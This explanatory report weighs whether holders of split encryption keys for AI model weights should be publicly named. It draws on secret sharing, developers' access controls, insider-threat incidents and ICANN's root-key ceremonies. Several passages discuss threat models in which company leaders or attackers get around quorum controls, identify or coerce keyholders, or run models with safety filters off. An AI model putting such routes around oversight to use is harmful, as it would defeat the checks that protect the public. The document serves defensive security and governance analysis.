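# Public or confidential identities for people who hold keys to AI model weights

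## What keyholders for model weights would do, and who could know their names

The weights of an AI model are the billions of numbers, produced by training, that it uses to turn a question into an answer. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. A developer could therefore encrypt them and split the key among several people, the keyholders, so that no single person could unlock or copy the model. The cryptography for this is decades old, but the developer would still have to decide whether to make the keyholders' names public. Publishing the names would let outsiders judge whether the keyholders are independent of the company and notice when one drops off the list. Withholding them would make it harder for criminals and spies to find someone to threaten, bribe or rob.

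Few authors have discussed whether the people who hold keys to AI model weights should be publicly named, but other institutions have had to decide a similar question. Anyone can look up the keyholders for the internet's root key, which underlies the system for authenticating internet addresses. Cryptocurrency firms and courts under threat have often preferred to keep identities secret.

### Why the weights need a lock

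Someone who steals a leading model's weights avoids the cost of training it and pays only to run it. The American research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. The thief also escapes the restrictions and monitoring that the developer imposes on its customers, and the developer cannot recall the copy. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly.

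Encryption is the usual precaution for model weights. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide to security controls for AI systems, recommends it along with limits on who can access the weights. But the key then has to be guarded instead of the weights, and a key that fits on a slip of paper is much quicker to smuggle out than the terabytes of a frontier model's weights.

### Splitting the key

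*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) points out that if one person keeps the only copy of a key, a single death or broken computer can destroy it, but each additional copy is another chance for theft or betrayal. Shamir's solution was to divide the key into n pieces, called shares, so that any k of them can rebuild it but k − 1 reveal nothing about it.

A small example shows how. Let the secret be the number 11, and let any 3 of 5 people be able to recover it. The dealer, meaning the person or machine that makes the shares, picks two random numbers, say 4 and 3, and writes down the curve

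q(x) = 11 + 4x + 3x²

keeping only the remainder after division by a prime number, here 17. The five shares are the values of q at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which come to 1, 14, 16, 7 and 4. Three points determine a curve of this type, so any three keyholders can work back to q(0), the secret. For the holders of the shares at 1, 2 and 3, the calculation is

3·q(1) − 3·q(2) + q(3) = 3 − 42 + 16 = −23

and −23 plus twice 17 is 11.

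Now suppose a thief has the shares 1 and 14 but not the 16. If s is the missing share, the same formula gives the secret as s − 39. Since s could be any of 17 numbers, so could the secret, and all 17 are as likely as they were before the theft. The same reasoning applies to real keys, which are far too long to guess.

The quorum is the number of keyholders who must act together, written "3 of 5" here and "k of n" in general. Keyholders can also block access by refusing to act. If three of the five refuse, the remaining two are too few to open anything. The smallest group that can block access, called the blocking group, has n − k + 1 members, which is three for 3 of 5. A rule of 4 of 5 makes theft harder, since a thief needs four shares, but it lets two keyholders block access. Shamir favoured n = 2k − 1, which makes the number needed to open equal to the number needed to block.

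The power to block is a safeguard if the three missing keyholders refused an improper order, but a hazard if someone kidnapped them. A developer might want a spare key for emergencies, but whoever held it could decrypt the weights without the quorum. RAND rules out such ways around the quorum at the highest of its five security levels, which is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. A developer that followed this advice would lose the encrypted weights for good if three of its five key shares were lost.

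The quorum also counts shares, and one person may hold several. The payment-card industry's *PIN Security Requirements* describe a 3-of-5 scheme in which one custodian may hold two shares, so two people can be enough. Shamir suggested giving a company's president three shares, enough to act alone. If a developer published "3 of 5" on its website, the figure would therefore mean little unless the developer also said how many people held the five shares.

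### What the quorum would control

Keyholders cannot use the key to stored weights to control weights that someone has already decrypted. An ordinary server keeps the decrypted weights in memory while it answers customers, and an intruder or a dishonest administrator can try to copy them from there. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a partial remedy, the hardware enclave, which is a protected region of a processor that has a key built into the chip and encrypts any data that leaves it. A remote user can also check which program the enclave is running before interacting with it. Keyholders could use this check to release the key only to a machine running software they had approved, which would let them approve one use of the model without approving every use.

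Five people could not convene for each customer's question, so a workable design would require the quorum only for rare events: copying the weights to another data centre, restoring them from a backup, or changing the software that may read them. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) discusses a more demanding idea, shared model governance, in which every party must agree before a model can be trained or run. One way to do this is to split the model itself, so that each party holds a different part of the weights. Little work exists on that approach, and splitting only the key is easier, though it provides less protection.

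How much protection an enclave gives depends on who owns the building it runs in. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) points out that the makers of commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks from what their enclaves are designed to resist. That gap matters against burglars, but it matters more against the chips' owners, who can send a technician to them at any hour.

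### Thieves outside, leaders inside

Published security advice is mostly about theft by outsiders. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, written in consultation with security staff from frontier developers, assumes an opponent comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Splitting keys is already close to mainstream advice. The draft standard calls for two people to authorise critical operations on the most capable models, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report on protecting the techniques behind AI models (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), recommends splitting the most sensitive keys among several parties.

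In the draft standard, however, the company decides which models need protection, and its own chief security officer or site manager accredits the facilities. This is a sensible way to keep spies out, but it does nothing to stop a chief executive and a few colleagues from running the model with its restrictions off, for their own ends, without a copy ever leaving the premises. The closest case RAND describes is what it calls organisationally approved access, in which some or all of a company's executives knowingly let an adversary in, perhaps for money, but the model still ends up serving an outsider.

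A 2026 forum post, *mythos and ai enabled coups*, argues that Anthropic's Mythos model lets a small group attack important digital infrastructure faster and with less expertise, so seizing power takes fewer people. The post is about hacking and gives no evidence about any company's executives. If the argument is right, such leaders would need fewer helpers, which weakens the protection that comes from some helpers refusing to take part. Requiring a quorum of keyholders would add back a few people who can refuse.

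If the scheme only has to stop thieves, all five keyholders could be loyal employees, and their loyalty would help. A 3-of-5 scheme protects against leaders only if at least three keyholders would refuse an improper order, because leaders who control three keyholders can unlock the weights themselves. More generally, there must be at least as many independent keyholders as it takes to block an unlock. This requirement is easy to meet on paper, and the argument over names is largely about who gets to check whether it is met in practice.

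### The case for publishing the names

Shamir thought his secret-sharing scheme ideal for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests". Five vice-presidents who report to the same chief executive do not fit that description, although the mathematics is the same for them. Outsiders who do not know who the keyholders are cannot tell whether they are independent, because they cannot ask who pays them, who appointed them, and what they would lose by refusing an order.

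Publishing names also makes replacements visible. Keyholders retire and fall ill, so any scheme must allow successors, and Shamir showed how to issue fresh shares without changing the key. The encrypted weights don't change either, so if the names are confidential, outsiders can't see that a keyholder has been replaced. Leaders who wanted control could fill three seats with compliant people as keyholders retired one by one, without confronting anyone. If the list were public, journalists, employees and the departing keyholder could comment on each change, and they might notice the pattern at the second one, before the leaders had filled the third seat.

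Keyholders whose names are public will also have to answer publicly if they help unlock the model for a bad purpose. If they refuse, they can point to their reputation and may find allies. The company can dismiss an unnamed keyholder who refuses without anyone outside learning of the refusal.

All this assumes that somebody investigates the named keyholders, and an investigation may miss a private loan or a promised job. A public list also doesn't reveal whether leaders have won over a keyholder who stays in the role.

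### The case for withholding them

RAND observes that attacks on people often begin with a search for individuals who have access and are vulnerable or influential. A published list of keyholders would spare an attacker that search, and a published quorum would show how many of them he needs. The attack need not be sophisticated. RAND notes that even minor criminals can find out where someone lives and threaten violence, and that they can use friends and relatives as leverage too. If the quorum is three of five, an attacker who intimidates three keyholders can get the weights unlocked or keep them locked.

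Publicly naming keyholders also makes bribery and deception easier. According to RAND, a recruiter can hide whom he works for and fit his story to the target's beliefs, such as by telling an employee who wants slower AI progress that the scheme will slow it down. A biography listing a keyholder's employers, causes and published opinions would help persuade the public of the keyholder's independence, but it would also help a recruiter tailor his story.

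Disclosure is also hard to undo, because a company cannot make people forget a name. If secrecy proves a mistake, the company can still publish the name later. A former keyholder may remain a target for robbery for years after resigning, since three old shares can still rebuild the same key until their holders destroy them.

These arguments are serious, and they are strongest when the attacker has modest resources. An intelligence service with a billion-dollar budget can tap phones or place its own recruit inside the company, so secrecy from the public may only delay it. There are also other defences. At its highest security level, RAND calls for personal protection of executives, whose names are usually public anyway, and of others who handle sensitive material. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add travel restrictions, reviews of social media profiles, a duty to report relationships that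 could expose someone to coercion and, at the extreme, living quarters on site. Few independent outsiders would accept living this way to hold a key.

### What to disclose, and to whom

The keyholders' identities include several facts, and a developer could publish some and keep others confidential.

| Fact | What it lets someone check | What it gives an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| The person's name | Ties to the company's leaders; replacements | A target, and often a home address |
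| The employer | How many seats the company's own staff fill | A shorter list of suspects |
| The number of seats, people and shares | How many people can open or block | How many people to reach |
| Where each share is kept | Whether one party controls several shares | A place to rob, or proof that the keyholder has nothing at home |
| Who took part in a given decision | Whether anyone ever refuses | Who is compliant, and whether a threat worked |

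Some of these facts can be published with little risk. The number of seats helps an attacker a little, but outsiders need it to work out the blocking group. Publishing a keyholder's employer can be riskier, since "a professor at a large university" hides a person fairly well but "a lawyer at a firm of four" hardly does. Participation in decisions can stay secret even when names are public. An extortionist who cannot learn which three keyholders approved a request has trouble confirming that his victim obeyed, much as a secret ballot makes it hard for a vote buyer to check how people voted.

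Each fact can also go to a different audience. A developer could show a sealed register, a list of keyholders withheld from the public, to a regulator or an auditor. A regulator may be able to compel answers, whereas the company usually chooses and pays its auditor. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* similarly proposes sending indicators of insider threats mainly to regulators in confidence and leaving them out of the public summary. A sealed register lets one competent body look for conflicts of interest and notice when keyholders are replaced, but if that body is lazy or friendly with the company, nobody else can make these checks.

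Keyholders could also know one another's names. They could then discuss a suspicious request and refuse it together, but they could also collude, and an attacker who captured one might learn the names of the rest. Keyholders who don't know one another must each decide alone whether a request is proper.

The company can also put pressure on keyholders, and confidentiality usually doesn't prevent this because the company still knows who they are. Its leaders know each keyholder's salary, contract and home address, and can offer a promotion or threaten a lawsuit with no outsider watching for either. Keeping the names from the public therefore hinders thieves but not the company's leaders, and it removes the public scrutiny that might have restrained those leaders. To hide the keyholders from the company as well, an outside body would have to choose them, and the company would see only that a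 key share was valid, not who held it. The company would then have to trust that the keyholders existed and would turn up when needed, and the power to pressure them would pass to the outside body.

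## What AI developers disclose about who can reach the weights

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, requires two people to approve access to its model weights. It disclosed the rule in May 2025, when it activated AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a tier of protections for models that might help someone build a chemical or biological weapon. Two-party approval is one of more than 100 security controls at that level. An accompanying report also lists limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems, which would slow a thief trying to copy terabytes of weights.

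Anthropic had explained the principle two years earlier in its post *Frontier Model Security*. Under two-party control, no employee has standing access to the critical systems. An engineer who needs to get in asks a colleague for time-limited access and gives a business reason. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes a similar rule that requires several parties to approve access to the storage holding sensitive weights. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) instead matches dangerous capabilities with security levels devised by RAND, and leaves the choice of controls mostly open.

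None of these documents gives the number or names of employees who can approve access, and none describes a key share held by someone outside the company. A developer could have made such an arrangement without announcing it, but then the public would have no reason to rely on it.

The people who approve a model's release are easier to identify. Anthropic's policy gave that decision to the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer", and in 2024 the company announced that its co-founder Jared Kaplan would become the Responsible Scaling Officer. Kaplan was already a public figure, but an engineer who approves access requests probably isn't, so naming the engineer would create a risk that naming Kaplan did not.

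### What two-party approval can and can't stop

In key-share terms, two-party approval is a quorum of 2 of n, where n is the number of employees who may approve. If n is 50, a lone thief on the staff has to recruit or deceive one colleague, which is a real obstacle. But leaders who want the weights for their own ends need only two compliant people among the 50. To block them, 49 approvers (50 − 2 + 1) would have to refuse.

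Publishing those 50 names would give an attacker 50 targets and help outsiders very little, because they could not plausibly establish that 49 employees of one company are independent of its chief executive. Names are much more useful to the public when the list is short and the quorum is a large part of it, as when 3 of 5 keyholders must agree.

Two-party approval is also easier to undo than a split key, because it usually depends on software that checks for the second person's consent, and an administrator may be able to change that check. Anthropic's controls include stricter procedures for changing its systems, which should make it harder for an administrator to do this alone. Those procedures are little help if the company's leaders order the change, since the reviewers work for the company too.

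### The insiders whom the rules leave out

Anthropic aimed its ASL-3 controls mainly at sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state. The forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* quotes the passage that lists the attackers in scope from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling increasingly dangerous models. They include criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and internal employees. State programmes are in scope only if they use broad techniques that do not single out the company.

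Anthropic's policy classifies employees by their access to the systems that process model weights. A "basic" insider has no access, while a "sophisticated" insider has lasting access or can request it for a limited time. Anthropic promised robust controls against basic insiders but put sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders out of scope.

By this definition every keyholder is a sophisticated insider, even one who knows little about computers. The standard therefore includes no commitment about the people a developer would have to decide whether to name. The company still has some protection against them, since two-party approval is mostly useful against an employee who can request access. But it can meet its published standard even if two of its approvers could steal the weights together.

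Readers of the forum post also disagreed about who counts as an insider. Anthropic runs its models on computers that belong to cloud companies such as Amazon and Google, and some of those companies' staff can physically reach the machines. A dishonest Amazon technician is an attacker the controls must stop if "insider" means only Anthropic's own staff, but is outside their scope if it means anyone with lasting access to the machines. Under either definition, even a complete public list of Anthropic's approvers would omit the technician, so it would not name everyone who might reach the weights.

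People can also misuse a model without obtaining its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an incident that Anthropic learned of from an outside tip in April 2026. A few contractors at data-labelling firms had obtained a credential that let them use models outside their assigned work. For roughly two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took any weights. Keyholders for the weights would have had nothing to approve or refuse. The tip lends some support to the case for openness, because an outsider noticed something the company had missed for weeks.

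Developers are more open about reporting thefts of weights than about who could commit them. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for regulating large developers, defines a "Critical Safety Incident" to include the unauthorised removal of a model's weights. If a chief executive orders a copy and two obedient employees approve it, the company can argue that the copy was authorised. A reporting duty with that definition might therefore never apply to the misuse that independent keyholders are supposed to prevent.

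### How much a secret name would slow an attacker

RAND recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, reducing the number of people authorised to use those systems, and running a programme to detect insider threats.

The number of people with access matters even when two people must approve. As a rough calculation, suppose each person with access has a 1 in 100 chance of working for a thief in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least two of them do is about 0.4% if ten people have access, but about 26% if a hundred do. The risk of theft could be lower than these figures because the two corrupt employees might never find each other, or higher because a thief who knows the rule will try to recruit a second person once he has the first.

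RAND also sorts attackers into five levels by the resources they can spend on a single operation. The last column below is an inference about keyholders, not a RAND finding.

| Attacker | People, time and budget | Likely effect of an unpublished name |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Usually enough to end the attempt |
| Opportunistic professional | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Often enough, unless the name leaks |
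| Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | Delays a syndicate; an insider may know the name already |
| Capable state, ordinary operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Costs some of the year |
| Most capable states, top priority | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Very little |

Keeping names unpublished would almost certainly not stop a capable state from identifying keyholders. RAND assumes that attackers at the fourth level and above have specialists in recruiting human sources and can intercept communications. They would know which company to target and roughly what a keyholder does. If the same few people travelled to the same building whenever the company moved its weights, phone records alone might identify them.

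The delay could still help if keyholders changed faster than a spy agency could identify them. This would work only if departing keyholders destroyed their old shares. Frequent changes would also give the company's leaders more chances to replace keyholders quietly.

The table implies that withholding names works best against people with little money and no special powers, including most of the journalists and academics who might check a keyholder's independence. A company that keeps its list confidential can be fairly sure of keeping it from them, but not from a foreign intelligence service.

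### Fewer people with access, or more?

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that the leaders of an AI project could seize power by building systems that are secretly loyal to them or by keeping the most powerful capabilities to themselves. The paper recommends that AI projects enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share frontier systems with multiple stakeholders. It also recommends that governments increase their oversight of the leading projects.

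Developers can share systems more widely and still follow RAND's advice to reduce access, because RAND is mainly concerned with who can copy the weights, while Davidson and his co-authors are mainly concerned with who can use the model. A developer could let several independent institutions use its best model through a server, while allowing only a handful of people to approve moving the weights. The institutions would then have capabilities that match those of the company's leaders, without each holding a copy that a thief could steal.

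The proposal focuses more on rules, audits and shared use than on cryptographic keys, but its reasoning also applies to keys. If the danger comes from the company's leaders, they should not be able to authorise access on their own, and someone independent of them should be able to see who can authorise it. In this case, the conflict with protection against spies is harder to resolve.

Developers already show some outsiders material they withhold from everyone else. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on the risks of AI systems automating research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic gave METR a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. METR tried to indicate where non-public evidence had informed its conclusions. A developer could similarly show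 a reviewer a confidential list of its keyholders. However, a reviewer who saw the list only once would not know if a keyholder was replaced the following month.

### Could a company keep its list secret?

A secret list of keyholders would be hard to confine to one document, because the keyholders would probably also appear in the company's contracts, payment records and calendars. Anyone who could read enough of those records could reconstruct the list. Two incidents in the autumn of 2026 tested how well AI companies protect such information.

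In October the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's sales, human resources and IT systems in under 12 hours (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). The Washington Post reviewed a draft of Cathedral's findings, and 凤凰网 relayed the newspaper's account in Chinese (*前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统*, 2026). The agents got in through weaknesses in other companies' commercial software and reached meeting notes, details of salaries and job offers, and internal messages in which staff discussed advanced AI models.

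Cathedral called this evidence of a severe mismatch between new methods of attack and the defences around America's most sensitive technology. Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but disputed its importance. It said Cathedral had tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed before turning to the outside products. Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it cut off access the same day, and that the researchers never touched model weights, the code of its AI systems or customers' conversations with Claude. It accused Cathedral of breaking the rules of Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, which pays researchers for reporting flaws, and of not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to the absolute minimum.

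Both companies have an interest in their version of events. Cathedral sells AI security tools to the US government and to businesses. Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the coding company Cognition, reviewed the report at the Post's invitation. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem that many companies share, and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better.

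Both sides agree that the weights stayed out of reach but records about staff did not, which is the most important point for keyholders. A company that relied on its keyholders' anonymity would have to protect their contracts and payments about as well as the weights, and do so in departments that normally use ordinary office software. Neither account suggests that Cathedral found or looked for a list of people who can approve access.

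In the other incident, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October 2026. He was accused of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), he had no authority to enter the room, where participants often discussed confidential research, strategy and dealings with governments. OpenAI staff found the recorder about two days after it was installed. The complaint also alleges that he had inquired about meeting rooms, calendars and where "leadership and exec" met, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026). OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

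He pleaded not guilty on 6 November. Prosecutors say that the Saudi government initially paid for one-way tickets for his wife and son, and that a member of the Saudi military rebooked them after the original flight was cancelled. His lawyer replied that the man was the wife's brother-in-law and that she had left because of a visa problem, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), which relays The Wall Street Journal. He faces a single charge, which concerns intercepting conversations, and the government did not allege that any state was involved when it announced the arrest.

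If the allegations are true, an employee who had worked at the company for little more than a year could get close enough to its leaders to record them, without stealing a password or holding a senior post. Keyholders would be exposed in the same way. They have to coordinate to form a quorum, and if the same three names appear together in a calendar before every transfer of the weights, the calendar identifies them nearly as well as a published list would. Keyholders from outside the company would be harder for an employee to spot, though someone would still have to invite them.

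Anonymous people can also reveal their identities through what they write. *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models can link anonymous accounts and texts to the people behind them. In the best result, the system found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches it proposed were correct. The best method without language models found almost none of the true matches.

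Those results come from people who had written a good deal online, and a keyholder who never mentions the role leaves much less evidence of who they are. Identification becomes more likely if the company tries to reassure the public with a partial description, such as "a retired judge with a background in computing", because some of the people who fit it will have published opinions, interviews or old forum posts that help to single them out.

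Even a system that identifies key holders correctly nine times out of ten sometimes picks the wrong person. If the real list of key holders is secret, that person can't easily show that he isn't on it, and a robber who believes the guess may demand a key share he has never had. If the list were public, the person could at least point to it.

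## Named keyholders of the internet's root key, and of a cryptographers' election

Twenty-one people help to guard the internet's root key. ICANN, the nonprofit organisation that coordinates internet names and addresses, has published their names and countries since 2010. The record since then shows how a public list works in practice, including when keyholders leave, as 17 of the original 21 have, or cannot travel, as happened during a pandemic. It is weaker evidence about the danger to the people listed, because the root key is worth far less to a thief than the weights of a leading AI model.

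### What the root key signs

The Domain Name System (DNS) converts names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. To find "simple.example", a computer starts at the root zone, which points to the servers for "example", and those servers point to "simple" (Davies, 2020, *Managing the trust anchor of the DNS against adversity*). An attacker who inserts a false answer can send a bank's customers to a copy of its website. To prevent this, the operators of each zone can sign their records so that computers can check that answers are genuine. The signatures form a chain that begins with the root key, which computers around the world trust in advance.

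The root key signs only other keys. Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone, signs the zone's records with a separate key of its own, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023). ICANN therefore needs the root key only about four times a year, to sign the keys that Verisign will use for the next three months.

A thief who copied the root key could sign a false key and use it to sign false records, but would still have to get those records to victims in place of the real ones. The thief couldn't read anyone's email or switch off the internet. ICANN warned in *The Key to the Internet and Key Ceremonies* (2023) that stories about seven people who hold the keys to the internet can overplay their significance. ICANN can also replace the root key, whereas a developer has no way to disable a stolen copy of its model.

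### A signing ceremony

ICANN keeps the root key at two sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California, and either site can stand in for the other. The key sits inside hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that use a key without revealing it. The modules never connect to a network, and staff switch them on only under strict controls, according to *Signing the root in public* (2025), a serving keyholder's account on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry.

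Each ceremony follows a written script. IANA, the arm of ICANN that operates the key, lists who must attend in *Key Ceremony Roles*. An administrator carries out the steps while an internal witness checks them and records any departure from the script. Two more staff members open the two safes, one containing the security modules and the other containing deposit boxes with the smart cards that activate the modules.

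The keyholders who attend are the cryptographic officers. Each brings a metal key to a deposit box, which holds a smart card in a sealed, numbered bag. The officers check that nobody has tampered with the bags. At least three of the site's seven officers must take part, because the module works only after three cards have been inserted, one at a time. IANA tries to have a fourth officer present in case one of the three can't complete the job. The participants then compare a short fingerprint of Verisign's request with the expected one to make sure they are signing the right keys. The module signs them, and staff send the result to Verisign.

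Every card has the same PIN, 11223344, which IANA publishes in its *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025). The PIN therefore keeps nobody out, and security depends on the locked building, the safes and the people watching.

An outside auditor and a representative of Verisign attend the ceremony, and journalists and other members of the public can volunteer as witnesses. It typically lasts about four hours, and three audit cameras record it while ICANN webcasts it, according to ICANN's *Review of Trusted Community Representation in Root Zone DNSSEC Key Signing Ceremonies* (2014). Since 2018 the webcast has been live on YouTube, and IANA's website has the records of every ceremony since 2010, according to APNIC's *DNS security and key ceremonies* (2021).

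The officers are witnesses as well as keyholders. ICANN's staff do the signing, and the officers never handle the root key. IANA expects them to report to other engineers on whether the staff followed the rules. An unnamed person could carry a metal key to Culpeper just as well, but outsiders would have little reason to believe their testimony. A developer that wanted its keyholders to vouch publicly for how it used its weights would likewise have to name at least some of them.

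### What an attacker would gain from a keyholder

Fourteen of the 21 keyholders are cryptographic officers, seven for each site. The other seven are recovery share holders, who do not attend ordinary ceremonies. Each keeps a smart card with one share of the key that encrypts the backups of the root key. IANA would need their cards only after a disaster, such as the failure of every security module.

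A gang that robbed three of the seven officers for Culpeper would have three metal keys to boxes in a safe inside a guarded building. It would still have to break into the building and the safe, and once there it could drill the boxes open without the keys. The gang could instead threaten the officers and send them to the next ceremony. But the officers don't operate the module. The gang would need an accomplice on ICANN's staff to do something improper in front of an auditor and three cameras, and the most the officers could do is keep quiet about it.

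Robbing the recovery share holders would take more work, because the quorum is five of seven. A thief with five cards could rebuild the key that decrypts the backups, but he would still need a backup. The backups stay at the two sites, and IANA forbids staff to take any card or device containing the current root key outside. The shares may not be in the holders' homes either, since IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives* recommends a deposit box at a local bank. Each year IANA checks that the shares are still where they should be, typically by having every holder send a photograph of the share together with a secret phrase.

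| | Cryptographic officers | Recovery share holders |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 14, seven for each site | 7 |
| What each person holds | A metal key to a box inside a site | A card with a share of the key to the backups |
| Quorum | 3 of 7 at one site | 5 of 7 |
| What a thief has after robbing a quorum | Three metal keys | The means to decrypt backups he doesn't have |
| Blocking group | 5 at one site, so 10 to stop both | 3 |
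| What ICANN can do if they are missing | Postpone, fetch their keys by courier, or drill the boxes | Create a new root key |

An extortionist might prefer to stop the signing. Each signature on the keys lasts at most 21 days, so each ceremony produces enough signatures to cover the coming quarter. If these ran out, computers that check signatures would start to reject genuine answers. But the extortionist would have to keep ten officers away, five from each site, and even that would probably only delay the signing. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025), staff would look for another date or ask the officers to send their keys by courier. If there was no time for that, staff would drill open the boxes and film the process.

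Because the officers' boxes can be drilled open, the officers are less useful to criminals, but they also can't really stop ICANN. Staff who control the building and both safes could get at the cards without any officer, and the PIN is public. They would struggle to hide this, because at the next ceremony they would have to explain broken boxes, opened bags and gaps in the logs to an auditor and at least three officers. The officers contribute most to detection, and IANA's policy describes "undetected" theft or misuse of the root key as completely unacceptable.

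Detecting misuse is less useful for model weights than for the root key. If ICANN misused the root key, engineers could stop trusting that key and move to a new one. But proof that a company's leaders had drilled open a box might come too late if they had secretly unlocked a model and used it to seize power. Keyholders meant to restrain the leaders must therefore hold something the company can't do without, which also makes them more attractive to rob.

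The recovery shares suggest a way to reduce that danger. A thief needs both the five cards and a backup from inside a guarded site, so threatening the holders is not enough. A developer could give its key shares to outsiders, as ICANN does, and keep the encrypted weights only at guarded sites, with no equivalent of the drill. This would be harder than it is for ICANN, whose backups fit on a few cards in a safe. A developer has to store terabytes and move them between data centres, and a spy who copied the encrypted weights during a transfer would then have a strong reason to threaten the people on the list.

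### Why the names are public

In April 2010, three months before the system started, ICANN (2010) announced that it would invite "recognized members of the DNS technical community" to help generate, back up and use the key. It wanted to give internet users at large more confidence in the signatures. ICANN barred anyone affiliated with itself, Verisign or the US Department of Commerce. Masato Minda, who worked for Japan's domain registry and became one of the first officers, told Japanese engineers in *TCRと私* (民田, 2010) that the aim was to make sure ICANN could not operate the key alone.

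In June 2010, ICANN published the names and countries of all 21 keyholders and their substitutes in IANA's *Launch TCR Selection*. It could have kept the names secret and asked an auditor to confirm that independent keyholders existed. But network operators all over the world had to decide whether to rely on the signatures, and some of them did not trust ICANN to act alone. If the names had been secret, those operators would have had to take ICANN's word that outsiders shared control.

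The current rule is in IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*, "trusted community representative" being ICANN's term for a keyholder. IANA publishes the name and country of residence of each person selected and no other personal information. It keeps the identities of other candidates confidential, along with any discussion of them, unless both sides agree to disclosure. (Its page of common questions mentions citizenship instead of residence, which is a small inconsistency.)

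The public list also gives each person's role, seat and years of service. It leaves out employers, although these matter most for independence. Outsiders can usually find out who the employers are, because ICANN prefers people who are already well known. In its *Call for volunteers as Trusted Community Representatives*, IANA expects that choosing recognised leaders will make the system easier to trust. Vinton Cerf, one of the first officers, had helped design the internet's basic protocols, and his career was well known.

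A developer that followed the same rule would publish, for example, "Maria Jensen, Denmark". That would be enough for a journalist to start checking her ties to the company if she were famous, but if she were an obscure accountant, several people might share her name, and the journalist would also need to know her employer. Leaving out a home address does little to protect someone well known, whose workplace and travel plans are often easy to find, and the root keyholders are safe mostly because they have so little worth stealing.

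### Watching the seats change hands

Every keyholder has a numbered seat, and IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists who has held each one since 2010. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* gives the date of every ceremony and usually the seats that changed holders there. Together, the two pages show six replacements in 2024 and 2025.

| Date | Seat | Who left | Who took over |
|---|---|---|---|
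| 25 April 2024 | Recovery share 1 | Moussa Guebre, Burkina Faso | Sebastian Castro, New Zealand |
| 25 April 2024 | Recovery share 6 | Norm Ritchie, Canada | John Curran, United States |
| 17 October 2024 | Officer 1, Culpeper | Frederico Neves, Brazil | George Michaelson, Australia |
| 12 February 2025 | Officer 3, El Segundo | João Luis Silva Damas, Portugal | Amante Morales Alvaran, Philippines |
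| 12 February 2025 | Officer 4, El Segundo | Carlos Martinez, Uruguay | Siren Hofvander, Sweden |
| 13 November 2025 | Officer 4, Culpeper | Robert Seastrom, United States | Lodrina Cherne, United States |

All six people who left had served since 2010. Under IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, a retiring keyholder attends one last ceremony to hand over to the successor. To secretly install a compliant keyholder, ICANN would have to falsify two public records and a video, and would need the departing keyholder's cooperation.

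IANA also publishes the names of its substitutes, so outsiders can often examine a successor in advance. John Curran was on the list in 2010, fourteen years before he received a recovery share. There were 12 substitutes in late 2026, seven of whom had joined in 2025. An attacker could also use the list to approach a substitute years before anyone else was paying attention to that person.

The list also shows that all seven officers for Culpeper changed between 2022 and 2025, three of them in 2022. Three is the quorum, so by the end of that year, people whom ICANN had appointed within the previous twelve months could have supplied all the cards needed to activate a module. This has an innocent explanation, since the three officers who left had each served for twelve years, but the list would have looked much the same if ICANN had wanted a compliant quorum.

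People can therefore see the replacements on a public list without recognising them as a takeover. IANA retires at most one officer per regular ceremony for long service, but this limit doesn't cover resignations. A developer with a 3-of-5 scheme could make a stricter promise, such as replacing no more than one keyholder a year for any reason. The third replacement would then come at least two years after the first, which would give journalists and employees time to look into each newcomer. The drawback is that a seat might stay empty for months after a death or resignation.

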